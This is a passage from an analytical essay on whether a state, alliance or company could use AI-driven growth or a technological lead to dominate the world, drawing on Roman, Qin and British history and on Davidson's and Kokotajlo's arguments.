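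The two outcomes differed most in whether the rising state could govern its conquests well enough to draw strength from them, as in the worked example. A hegemon was also more likely to last where no new powers entered from outside the system. An expanding empire puts pressure on the peoples beyond its border, who may respond by organising states of their own and become new opponents. Potential victims often failed to combine because each hoped others would bear the burden of resistance, or because they misjudged who the main threat was. They were also slow to copy the leader's reforms, because powerful people at home stood to lose from them. Geography had no consistent effect. The Aegean was an obstacle to Persia, but the Romans used the whole Mediterranean as a transport route.

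In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), Levy and Thompson argue that the theory applies only to Europe and perhaps to some other self-contained continents, where a strong army next door threatens everyone. It does not apply to the global maritime system, they say, because sea powers want access to markets more than territory. But ancient China was about as self-contained as a continental system can be, and Qin still conquered it.

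The political scientist Stephen Walt offers a different defence of the claim that states balance. He holds that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, which need not be the strongest. *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026) presents the world's reaction to Donald Trump's threats as unsurprising. By Walt's standard, Rhodes and Pergamon were balancing when they called in Rome, although this would not count as balancing in the study. The claim then holds, but it is no longer reassuring, because their balancing helped to produce a hegemon.

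Nexon's *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009) reviewed four books on the subject and found strong evidence against a natural tendency towards balance. A weak version of balance-of-power theory might survive. It would keep Waltz's account of the pressures on states but drop his prediction about where they lead, as Nexon explains in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009).

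Another weakness is how researchers draw a system's boundaries. If they define a system as roughly the area that an empire managed to conquer, they will find hegemony often. Rome dominated the Mediterranean, but a system that included the Parthian Empire, based in Iran, as a full member would look more like a balance between two powers. The choice of boundaries affects estimates of how often hegemony occurred more than it affects the explanation for it.

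### Where expansion stopped

All of these systems were regional, and each empire reached a point where going further cost more than it brought in. Early in the first century AD, the Greek geographer Strabo wrote that collecting tribute from Britain would take at least one legion and some cavalry, and that their cost would cancel out the tribute. The emperor Claudius invaded anyway in AD 43, and Rome kept three or four legions there for decades. In Germany, Rome lost three legions in an ambush in AD 9 and soon gave up trying to hold the land beyond the Rhine. The emperor Trajan conquered Mesopotamia from the Parthians in 116, and his successor Hadrian abandoned it the following year.

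Qin ignored the limit and suffered the consequences much sooner. After 221 BC the First Emperor sent armies and labourers to several frontiers at once, and Hui argues that the burdens of these projects quickly outweighed their benefits. His subjects faced so much tax, military service and forced labour that they had little to lose by rebelling. Revolts spread after his death, and the dynasty fell in 206 BC. But the Han dynasty rebuilt a unified empire using much of Qin's administrative system, and the states that Qin had absorbed never regained lasting independence.

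AI might raise this limit, because much of the cost of holding territory goes on soldiers, officials and informers. Kaufman and colleagues expect international systems to change quickly when rulers find better ways to administer an empire, and AI that could assess taxes, watch a population and operate armed drones would be a large improvement. In the worked example, halving the extra cost of each step doubled the number of profitable conquests. But Europe's colonial empires had the telegraph and still broke up in the twentieth century, partly because the people they ruled wanted their own states. AI would also help those people to organise and rival states to defend themselves, unless one actor's systems were much better than everyone else's. Rome kept meeting new opponents at its frontiers, but an actor with such a lead would not, because the international system now covers the whole world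 and no undiscovered power could arrive to restore the balance.

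## Economic growth as a route to dominance

Rome and Qin grew stronger by taking their neighbours' soldiers and taxes. A country can also overtake its neighbours through faster economic growth, which gives them less reason to fight. Britain did this in the Industrial Revolution, and at its peak it made almost a quarter of the world's manufactured goods. But its share of the world's total output never rose much above 9%.

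### Britain's share of world output

The table shows how world manufacturing shifted, using figures from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, part of a history textbook.

| Share of world manufacturing | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| United States | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 13.2% |
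| China | 32.8% | 33.3% | 19.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| India and Pakistan | 24.5% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 2.8% | 1.7% |

Another estimate, in an online sourcebook from Fordham University, gives Britain a higher peak of 31.8% in 1870, still well short of half, and 14% in 1913.

Britain's share of all world output, including farming and services, was much smaller, rising from about 1% in 1500 to 3% in 1700, 5% in 1820 and 9% in 1870. Adding India, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, all then part of the British Empire, brings the 1870 figure to about 22%.

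Industry gave Britain customers all over the world. Before the Industrial Revolution, its cotton makers could not compete with India's. By 1850 the county of Lancashire alone had nearly half the world's cotton spindles, and it still did in 1903, although by then anyone could buy the technology and Lancashire's wages were about six times Japan's. *Industrialization* (Crafts, 2014) attributes Lancashire's lead to its dense network of suppliers, skilled workers and traders, which was hard to reproduce elsewhere. Britain exported a quarter of its industrial output in 1851. It also invested heavily overseas, and *British Relative Economic Decline in the Aftermath of German Unification* (Crafts, 2020) puts its net income from foreign property in 1913 at 8.6% of gross domestic product (GDP).

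Britain was too small to outproduce the rest of the world combined. It had about 2.5% of the world's people in 1870, so the average Briton would have had to produce about 40 times as much as the average person elsewhere, but actually produced about four times as much.

Britain's growth was also slow by later standards. Total output grew by less than 2% a year until the second quarter of the nineteenth century. In 1830 British steam engines supplied only about 165,000 horsepower, and steam had its greatest effect on productivity after 1850, nearly a century after James Watt's patent. Most workers were in jobs that the new machines hardly affected. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of the workforce.

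British growth then slowed further just as growth in other countries sped up. Output per worker in Britain grew by about 2% a year between 1856 and 1873 but by less than 1% between 1899 and 1913. Crafts (1998) argues in *Forging Ahead and Falling Behind* that American growth in the early twentieth century was quite different in kind, and that natural resources and skills learned locally help to explain it. The United States also had a far larger home market, which made mass production of cars worthwhile there when it wasn't in Britain.

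British savers helped these rivals. Between 1871 and 1913, Britain invested 8% of its GDP at home and 4.7% abroad, while Germany invested 12.8% at home and 2% abroad. Crafts thinks British investors chose well, because foreign assets paid good returns and spread their risks. Like the owners of US Steel, they made themselves richer without preserving their lead.

### Growth that speeds up

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks AI could take a country much further than steam took Britain. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (August 2025), he argues that a country that led in AI might come to produce over 99% of world output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. That would give it a decisive strategic advantage by economic means alone. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative.

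Economies have recently grown more or less exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes stay the same. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one today, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

Davidson expects this to change after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do both the mental and the physical work people do. At present a country can use its output to build more machines, but it can't quickly add workers to run them. With AGI, it could also use its output to build AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output. Doubling the machines and the workers together roughly doubles output, which by itself gives steady exponential growth. But some of the new workers would be researchers, and their discoveries would make the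 rest more productive. Growth would then become superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate would keep rising.

Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y(t) is a country's output after t years, Y₀ is its initial output, and k is a constant. The equation follows from assuming that a country's growth rate at any moment equals k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

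Suppose two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01. The table shows their growth rates at the start.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Larger economy's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2% | 98% |

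In year 50 the equation divides by zero and output becomes infinite. That can't happen in a real economy, so the equation can only describe growth until resources or the limits of technology slow it down. Davidson's argument still works without infinite output. A country with 50% more output than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If both follow the same curve, it stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as its rival, or over 99% of their combined output. Davidson thinks that with the best possible technology, output might double in weeks.

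The change would be hard to notice at first. In the example, the larger economy's share rises by only eight percentage points in the first 25 years, then by 12 in the nine years after year 40. A rival watching the early figures would see a country growing at 3% or 4% a year, and countries have often grown that fast without becoming dominant.

World growth has sped up over the long run. It averaged about 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1820, 0.9% from 1820 to 1870, 2.1% from 1870 to 1913 and 4.9% from 1950 to 1973, before falling back to about 3%. In 1500 China and India each produced nearly a quarter of world output, so under the equation their lead over Britain should have kept growing. But Britain overtook both in manufacturing because it industrialised first, which means k was not the same everywhere. This is encouraging for a small country that leads in AI, and it weakens the idea that size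 alone would decide the outcome.

### Trade, supply chains and precedent

Davidson then raises several objections to his own argument and revises it to account for trade. If countries trade freely, they grow more like one large economy than like several small ones, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any country in it. The United States has about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading with each other, their bloc, with the other 75%, would grow faster. With starting sizes of 1 and 3 and the same k as before, the American share would fall from 25% to under 5% in 30 years. The United States also could not easily bargain for a larger share, because it would have little leverage if it faced becoming insignificant without a deal.

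A country that wants to outgrow the world therefore has to start with more than half of world output. Davidson finds it plausible that an AI leader would reach that share. In a footnote, he cites Britain, saying its share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. America's share can't rise eightfold, since that would bring it to 200%, so he instead multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight. That raises the ratio from 1 to 3 now to 8 to 3, which gives the United States about 72% of world output. The same calculation for China, starting from 1 to 4, gives two-thirds.

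The arithmetic is right, but the choice of dates is generous. Britain's share had already risen from about 1% to 3% by 1700, before the Industrial Revolution. From 1700 to its height in 1870, British output rose about 3.3 times relative to the rest of the world. The same relative growth would give the United States a 53% share, just over the threshold. Britain's share of world population also nearly tripled between 1500 and 1870, which accounts for about half of the eightfold increase. AI might substitute for population growth, since a country could run more copies of its AI systems much faster than it could raise more children.

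A group of allies could also pass the threshold together. Davidson lists the United States at 25% of world output, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. These add up to 50.5%, so the group would lose its majority if any member left.

The next difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. For example, only the Dutch company ASML produces the machines required to make the most advanced chips. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more of these chips. Davidson replies that a break in trade would hurt every country. If the United States already had more than half of world output, and a sudden break cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the United States would still have more than half. It could also separate gradually, so that its output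 never fell, or threaten a break to get a deal that let it keep outgrowing the others. With output doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover any losses.

This reply depends on the losses being roughly equal. If the United States produced 60% of world output and its output fell by two-thirds, while the other countries' output fell by only half, the two sides would end up producing the same amount. The leader could best protect itself by making sure before the break that it was the less dependent side.

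Davidson also raises a more unusual objection, that a group which outgrows the rest sets a precedent that could be used against its own members. If 100 people each had 1% of the economy, any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone invited to join the first bloc should see this coming, and might prefer a world in which no group ever outgrows the rest.

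Davidson answers that people sometimes take such risks anyway, for example by staging coups. Members might also use AI to make promises they could not break. He finds two other replies more convincing. A bloc united by an ideology, such as democracy, could trust that no smaller group inside it would find an equally strong reason to split off. And if the leader is a single country, its government can stop one half of the economy from abandoning the other.

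The history of India also suggests that fear of being the next target does little to deter states from helping a rising power. The Marathas helped the English East India Company against Tipu Sultan, then had to fight it themselves. However, the reply about governments applies only to a single country, and an alliance with barely half of world output would have to rely on ideology or promises.

Davidson is least sure whether the leading country could stop others from copying its technology. He deliberately leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader, and thinks it probably could outgrow them, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. Britain's investors made no such effort, and a country run mainly for its citizens' prosperity would have little reason to, because refusing profitable trades makes a country poorer in the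 short run, even if it increases its share of world output.

### Could one company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might automate AI research before anyone else, then extend its lead by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. By then, AI would do far more thinking than people, so the company would control nearly all of the world's mental work.

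A company leading in AI would still need factories, machines and robots. Davidson puts the rest of the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, roughly four times annual world output. Even a company spending $1 trillion a year could not buy more capital than that. It would have to build machines that build more machines before a competitor caught up in AI.

Davidson assumes, generously in his view, that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If its capital doubles every month, it has $512 trillion at the end of that period, which is more than everyone else has.

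He originally thought this unlikely. He estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI arrived. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion, even if everyone else built nothing. The company would also need its government not to intervene.

Davidson later added a note saying that he had counted the company's nine months from the wrong moment. AGI might be followed by a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips. The company would then begin its nine months with much better AI than he had assumed, and could perhaps design machines that doubled much faster. He now finds the company's success more plausible but would still bet against it, partly because established manufacturers such as ASML could demand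 a large share of the gains in return for their help.

The revision makes the argument depend on a very rapid jump in AI's abilities. If AI improves over years and several developers stay roughly level, no company will have far better AI than its competitors for nine months. Each company would face a long contest in which its competitors could also build robots.

Today's figures are also further from Davidson's $1 trillion than they look, because Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion mostly pay for the use of other companies' data centres, which can't build more data centres.

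### Resources in space

A lead in growth would not last forever, because the leader would eventually run out of useful things to discover, and countries with worse technology could then catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could stay ahead by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might increase its output a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials.

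Suppose the leader has 90% of world output when travel and industry in space become practical, and every country claims space resources in proportion to its output. The leader's share stays at 90%, but the leader now also owns 90% of the solar system's energy and materials. Other countries can't copy these resources, so the leader keeps a permanent advantage even after they match its technology. This is the step in Davidson's argument that comes closest to lock-in.

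Space could also turn a moderate lead into a much larger one, if whoever arrived first could take nearly everything there. A country with 60% of world output might then end up with over 90% of the solar system. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take this much. Other countries would have strong reasons to prevent it, although the leader might persuade them to accept it by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty on Earth.

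Britain also used an early lead to claim distant resources, in North America and Australia. The American colonies then became independent, and the United States overtook Britain in manufacturing before 1900. A country keeps distant resources permanently only if those who go out to use them stay loyal. It might send obedient machines instead of people, but it would have to be sure they would stay obedient for a very long time, at distances where correcting them would be slow.

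### Economists who expect much less

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. One common reason is that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Suppose half the time it takes to build a house goes on design and permits, and the other half on construction. If AI makes the first half instant and leaves the second unchanged, builders finish houses twice as fast, but further improvements in design and permitting won't speed them up any more. Steam power similarly transformed cotton spinning in Britain long before it did much for farming or domestic service.

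*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), a report by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, collects forecasts of AI's effect on GDP. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimates that AI will raise American GDP by 0.9% to 1.6% over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects it to raise world GDP by 7% over the same period. Among forecasts in which people still do some of the work, the highest is 20% to 45%, from researchers at the Bank for International Settlements. For comparison, the council estimates the gain from the earlier information technology revolution at about 14%.

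None of these would bring the United States near half of world output. Even if it gained 45% and no other country gained anything, its share would rise from 25% to about 33%. With Acemoglu's figures, its share would stay at about 25%.

The council suggests that recent spending already rules out the lowest forecasts, because investment in AI added 1.3% to GDP at an annual rate in the first half of 2025. But building data centres counts towards GDP whether or not anyone later uses them profitably, and the forecasts are mainly about lasting gains from using AI.

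The exception in the council's list is economist Robin Hanson's 2001 estimate. He calculated that the economy would grow by 45% or more each year if machines could do every task that people do. At that rate, the United States would pass half of world output in three years if other economies did not grow. Davidson and most economists therefore disagree largely about whether AI will do nearly all work or leave important parts of it to people. The council limits its analysis to AI that can do only some tasks, which is a large omission because some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

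### The White House and the Great Divergence

The council's paper takes its title from "the Great Divergence," the historian Kenneth Pomeranz's name for the period when industrial countries pulled ahead of the rest. The council asks whether AI will cause a second divergence, and presents the Trump administration's policies as groundwork for American dominance. The council is part of that administration, so it has an interest in finding that the policies will work.

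The British example supports Davidson's trading bloc better than it supports a single dominant country, because a group of countries moved ahead of the rest of the world together. Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from 23% in 1750 to 62% in 1900, but Britain never had more than about a third, even by the higher estimate, and the United States and Germany soon caught up with it. Crafts also dates the divergence in incomes earlier than the council does, since north-western Europe was already well ahead of Asia before the Industrial Revolution began.

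The council's evidence for an American lead in AI is mostly about investment and computing capacity. American companies received $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, though that leaves out Chinese public spending, which one estimate puts at $56 billion in 2025. In May 2025 the United States had about 74% of the AI computing capacity in a dataset that covers only a tenth to a fifth of the world total. The American lead in model performance was much smaller. The council cites a Microsoft report in which the best American models were only 11 months ahead of those from Israel, which ranked last of the seven countries listed.

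The council and Davidson also mean different things by dominance. Davidson's leader would have to turn down profitable sales abroad to keep other countries from growing with it, whereas the administration wants global dominance "through technology exports". Those exports could give American companies most of the world market for AI, but they could also help other countries grow. If a German factory used American AI to double its production, the increase would count toward Germany's output.

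## How long a technological lead lasts

A country that leads in AI can outgrow the rest of the world only if the others are slow to copy it. Britain had the same problem when it was the only country with mechanised cotton mills, and for more than a century it used laws to try to keep skilled workers and machines in the country. Foreigners copied the main spinning machine within about twenty years but took much longer to build industries that could compete with Britain's.

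### Britain's export bans

In 1719 the British Parliament made it a crime to entice skilled workers to leave the country. Recruiters risked a fine and prison. A worker abroad who ignored an official warning to return within six months lost the right to inherit property in Britain. The government was then mainly worried about watchmakers and iron founders, but Parliament extended the law as new industries grew. The BBC's *Industrial espionage* describes laws of 1774 that barred textile workers from going to America and banned the export of textile machinery and plans. Parliament added metalworking in the mid-1780s. The Gazette, the official government journal, printed summaries of the acts and warnings that the penalties also applied to anyone who helped.

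France ignored the law from the start. John Holker, a Catholic born near Manchester, worked for the French government for several decades. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, Holker learned how English industries worked, obtained samples and tools, and persuaded experienced workers to move to France. Parliament responded with more laws, but *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history based on unpublished archives, finds that France kept acquiring British workers and machines.

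Workers were harder to stop than machines, because a mechanic could board a ship and claim to be a farmer. Samuel Slater did this in 1789. He had apprenticed in an English mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines, and American manufacturing societies were encouraging people like him to immigrate. By the end of 1790 he had rebuilt the machines from memory in Pawtucket, Rhode Island, 19 years after Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill. A merchant in the Rhineland had a similar mill earlier, by about 1784.

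Foreign buyers could also have a banned machine smuggled out at a known price. The mathematician Charles Babbage wrote in 1832, in a passage reprinted by HackerNoon, that insuring such a shipment cost 30% to 40% of its value. Insurers who charged this and stayed in business must have lost fewer than 40% of the shipments, so most of the machines got through.

Some techniques took much longer to spread. Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke, a fuel made from coal, in Shropshire in 1709. French ironmasters did not manage it on a commercial scale until 1785, at Le Creusot, with the help of an English ironmaster. Much of the skill probably lay in judging coal and furnaces, which French workers had less experience doing and could not learn from drawings.

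The bans also divided British industry. Manufacturers who used the machines wanted to keep them from foreign competitors, while the engineers who built them wanted to sell them abroad. Babbage wrote in *On the Exportation of Machinery* that Parliament had sacrificed the machine makers. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that the people of Nottingham, a centre of lace and stocking making, petitioned Parliament in 1825 to keep the ban. In an 1826 debate, recorded in Hansard as *Exportation of machinery*, a member complained that machine makers could not fill £20,000 worth of orders. He said skilled machine builders were emigrating every day to make abroad what they could not legally export.

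In 1824 a parliamentary committee called the laws against emigration "unjust and impolitic" (Hansard). It heard that some British workers abroad wanted to return but stayed away because they wrongly thought they had left illegally. Parliament let workers leave freely that year and ended the controls on machinery exports in 1843. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the policy. He found that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the officials' ingenuity.

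Britain's lead in cotton outlasted the bans by about sixty years. The bans may have delayed a few competitors, but Lancashire's network of suppliers, skilled workers and traders protected that lead for longer, and nobody could smuggle the network abroad.

### Four years to a Soviet bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, one of the Soviet spies inside the American project during the war, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely followed. The design saved Soviet scientists time, but they still had to do most of the work, including finding uranium and building reactors to make plutonium.

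Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, cites the four years of the American nuclear monopoly (1945–1949) as evidence that a leading project can stay well ahead of a determined follower even when the follower has spies inside it. But the monopoly did not bring world domination. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and in those years the Soviet Union took control of most of eastern Europe. Even if American leaders had wanted to conquer the world, for much of their lead they had too few bombs to make a difference.

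### Thirty years at a hundred times the speed

Kokotajlo put the chance that one AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, even in a slow takeoff. He accepted the forecast of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster. He was responding to the many people who concluded that no single developer would dominate, since nobody had done so during the Industrial Revolution.

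Kokotajlo begins with how quickly military technology went out of date. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. He borrows the Elo ratings used in chess, in which a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state was at least 400 points stronger than the entire world of 30 years earlier. If so, a state 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them.

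Thirty years of progress would take 3 years if progress were 10 times as fast, and 0.3 years, or about 110 days, if it were 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo concludes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough.

The 30-year figure is the weakest part of this argument. Germany's army of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had trouble finding enough fuel and spare parts to keep its tanks moving. Better weapons may also win a war without giving the winner lasting control. The United States was at least a generation ahead of the Taliban in most military technology and won the opening campaign in 2001 within weeks, but the Taliban retook Afghanistan twenty years later.

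Kokotajlo also explains why nobody got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain's bans failed, he argues, because an economy has too many people and machines to keep secret. An AI project is smaller and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years, and he doubts that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research. He notes that AI companies can survive for years on investors' money, so the leader would not have to sell everything it invents.

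The leader would not have to make more discoveries than the rest of the world combined, either, because it could use everything others published while keeping its own discoveries secret. In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, and the first is a year ahead of the second. Spying and sales reduce that lead to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the industrial era. At 10 to 100 times the industrial-era speed, though, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

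### Counting the lead in ideas or in years

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later identified a more serious mistake. He had confused two ways of measuring a lead. The idea lead is the number of useful discoveries that the leader has and the follower lacks. The clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. In years, it equals the idea lead divided by the number of discoveries the follower makes per year.

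| | Slow period | Fast period |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries per year | 10 | 100 |
| Clock-time lead from 30 hoarded ideas | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| Hoarded ideas needed for a 3-year lead | 30 | 300 |

If a follower makes 10 discoveries a year, a leader with 30 secret discoveries is three years ahead. If everyone's research speeds up tenfold, the same 30 discoveries put the leader less than four months ahead, and it would need 300 to stay three years ahead.

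If every project kept all its discoveries secret, the leader would make extra discoveries as fast as it needed them. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. The growth equation in Davidson's argument relies on the same assumption, since each country grows only from its own output and the leader stays 14 years ahead throughout.

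Real projects learn much of what they know from public research. Suppose the leader gains 100 ideas a year, 90 of them from public sources, and the follower gains only those 90. The leader starts with 30 ideas it has kept private and adds 10 a year. Because the follower gains 90 ideas a year, a three-year lead now means being 270 ideas ahead. The leader therefore needs 24 years to rebuild the lead it had before research sped up, and longer if the follower makes any private discoveries. Kokotajlo compares public research to a strong wind pushing both cars, which shrinks the gap in seconds even as the gap in metres slowly grows.

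The result depends heavily on how much the leader discovers for itself. If 30 of its 100 yearly ideas are its own and 70 are public, a three-year lead amounts to 210 ideas, and the leader rebuilds it in six years. Kokotajlo suggests that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. But six years is a long time for a company to keep its secrets, and a real follower would make its own discoveries.

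He withdrew the claim that a leader had a reasonable chance of keeping its lead through a slow takeoff. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough, and that such leads are common in technology and plausible in AI. Some forces, such as the leader's greater appeal to investors and skilled staff, could lengthen the lead, but they would have to be very strong to make up for faster progress everywhere else.

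Christiano had meanwhile conceded part of the original argument, agreeing that it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated. He did not think the same of companies. The model partly supports this distinction, because a large country produces a greater share of the world's research than any one company in it. But a country also has more people who could leak its secrets.

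Kokotajlo's correction leaves open which kind of lead produces dominance. He had assumed that the lead in years needed for dominance shrinks as progress speeds up, for example from 30 years to 3 when research becomes ten times as fast. The required lead in ideas stays at 300, whether that means 30 years at 10 discoveries a year or 3 years at 100, so a leader with 30 hoarded ideas has a tenth of what it needs in either period. When a reader asked whether dominance depends on the idea lead, Kokotajlo replied that it might, called his model "a bit janky", and hoped for historical data to settle the question.

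Faster progress by everyone helps a secretive leader if only the idea lead counts, because the leader reaches 300 hoarded ideas sooner. It hurts the leader if the clock-time lead counts, because rivals need less time to catch up. Both leads probably matter. The idea lead determines how much better the leader's weapons or factories could be, and the clock-time lead determines how long it has to build them. The United States had an enormous idea lead in 1945, but it had few bombs until its clock-time lead had nearly run out. An AI developer less than four months ahead could deploy better software in that time, but would struggle to build many factories.

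The model also treats all ideas as equally hard to find. If the easiest discoveries come first, the leader must work on harder problems while the follower is still solving easier ones, and the gap closes faster. Kokotajlo accepts that discoveries get harder but has not added this to his model.

### Copying when AI does the research

In his Forethought essay, Davidson regards copying as the strongest objection to his claim that one country could outgrow the rest. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technologies others had already developed. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it had longer to think. Davidson believes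 the graph alone made o1 much easier to reproduce. Competitors can also train models on the answers of any AI system they can buy access to, and take apart any robot or chip they can get.

He expects much technology to spread even without theft. AI that can do mental work is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore compete to sell their services abroad. If German workers learned from these systems how to build advanced robots in German factories, those robots would build the next generation in Germany too. The American government could forbid such sales, but its companies would lose a lot of revenue and perhaps lose their customers to Chinese competitors.

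Davidson thinks an American-led group of countries is most likely to make the effort needed to block copying, by extending its chip controls to keep advanced AI from authoritarian states. A small group that seized power in a coup might also manage it, using obedient AI to run the government and block trade. A single company would have less trouble than a country, because its managers can refuse to sell something, whereas a country's companies compete with one another.

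Kokotajlo has replied that leaks would fall sharply once AI does the research, because few or no people would know the important secrets and no human spy could get a job in a research team of AI systems. He also thinks copying finished products would be too slow. If the leader's technology improves 100 times faster than usual, engineers who need a year to take a machine apart and reproduce it will end up with something long obsolete.

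Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too, so copying should speed up along with invention. He also doubted that spying spreads much technology compared with selling and publishing. Kokotajlo responded that in a very fast takeoff, AI six months behind could be perhaps 100 times slower at research. Davidson accepted that copying might then come too late.

Their disagreement therefore depends largely on the speed of the takeoff. If developers stay roughly level for years, a follower's AI will be nearly as good at copying as the leader's is at inventing, and most of Kokotajlo's reply no longer applies. His point about secrecy still holds, because a laboratory with fewer human researchers has fewer people who might talk or leave for a competitor. But AI also makes theft more rewarding in one way. Slater had to rebuild Arkwright's machines, whereas a thief who copied a model's weights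 (the numbers that training produces) would have the finished model at once.

### How far behind the followers are in late 2026

Researchers can now measure clock-time leads in AI directly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finds when a publicly available closed model (one whose weights its developer keeps private) first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 368.

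The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model, so any measurement depends partly on its date. Several leading open-weight models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at release, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

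The research organisation Epoch AI estimates from its own index that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in hacking and computer security in October, comparing closed models with the best open-weight one at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found gaps of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Public tests may understate the gap because developers can tune their models to them, deliberately or not.

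The last column of the table applies Kokotajlo's rule to these gaps. It shows how fast, relative to the industrial era, progress would have to be for each gap to contain 30 years' worth at the industrial-era pace.

| Follower and type of ability | Gap behind closed models | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general, 3 December | 93 days | 118 times |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, general, 3 December | 177 days | 62 times |
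| Best open-weight models, general, average since January | 4 months | 90 times |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity, October | 6–7 months | 51–60 times |

Every gap would therefore need progress near or above the top of Christiano's range, except in cybersecurity and for Ergo, where the middle of the range would be enough. Most of the gaps also overstate any one company's lead, because they compare open-weight models with whichever closed model reached the same level first. Anthropic's nearest competitors are OpenAI and Google, whose best models are also closed and are much closer to its own.

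The United States has a much larger lead in computing capacity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of its rooftop cooling equipment to estimate its power supply, and from that the number of Huawei chips it could run. The site has roughly the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much, and Cottier and Bye expect the Chinese site to stay far behind it until at least 2028.

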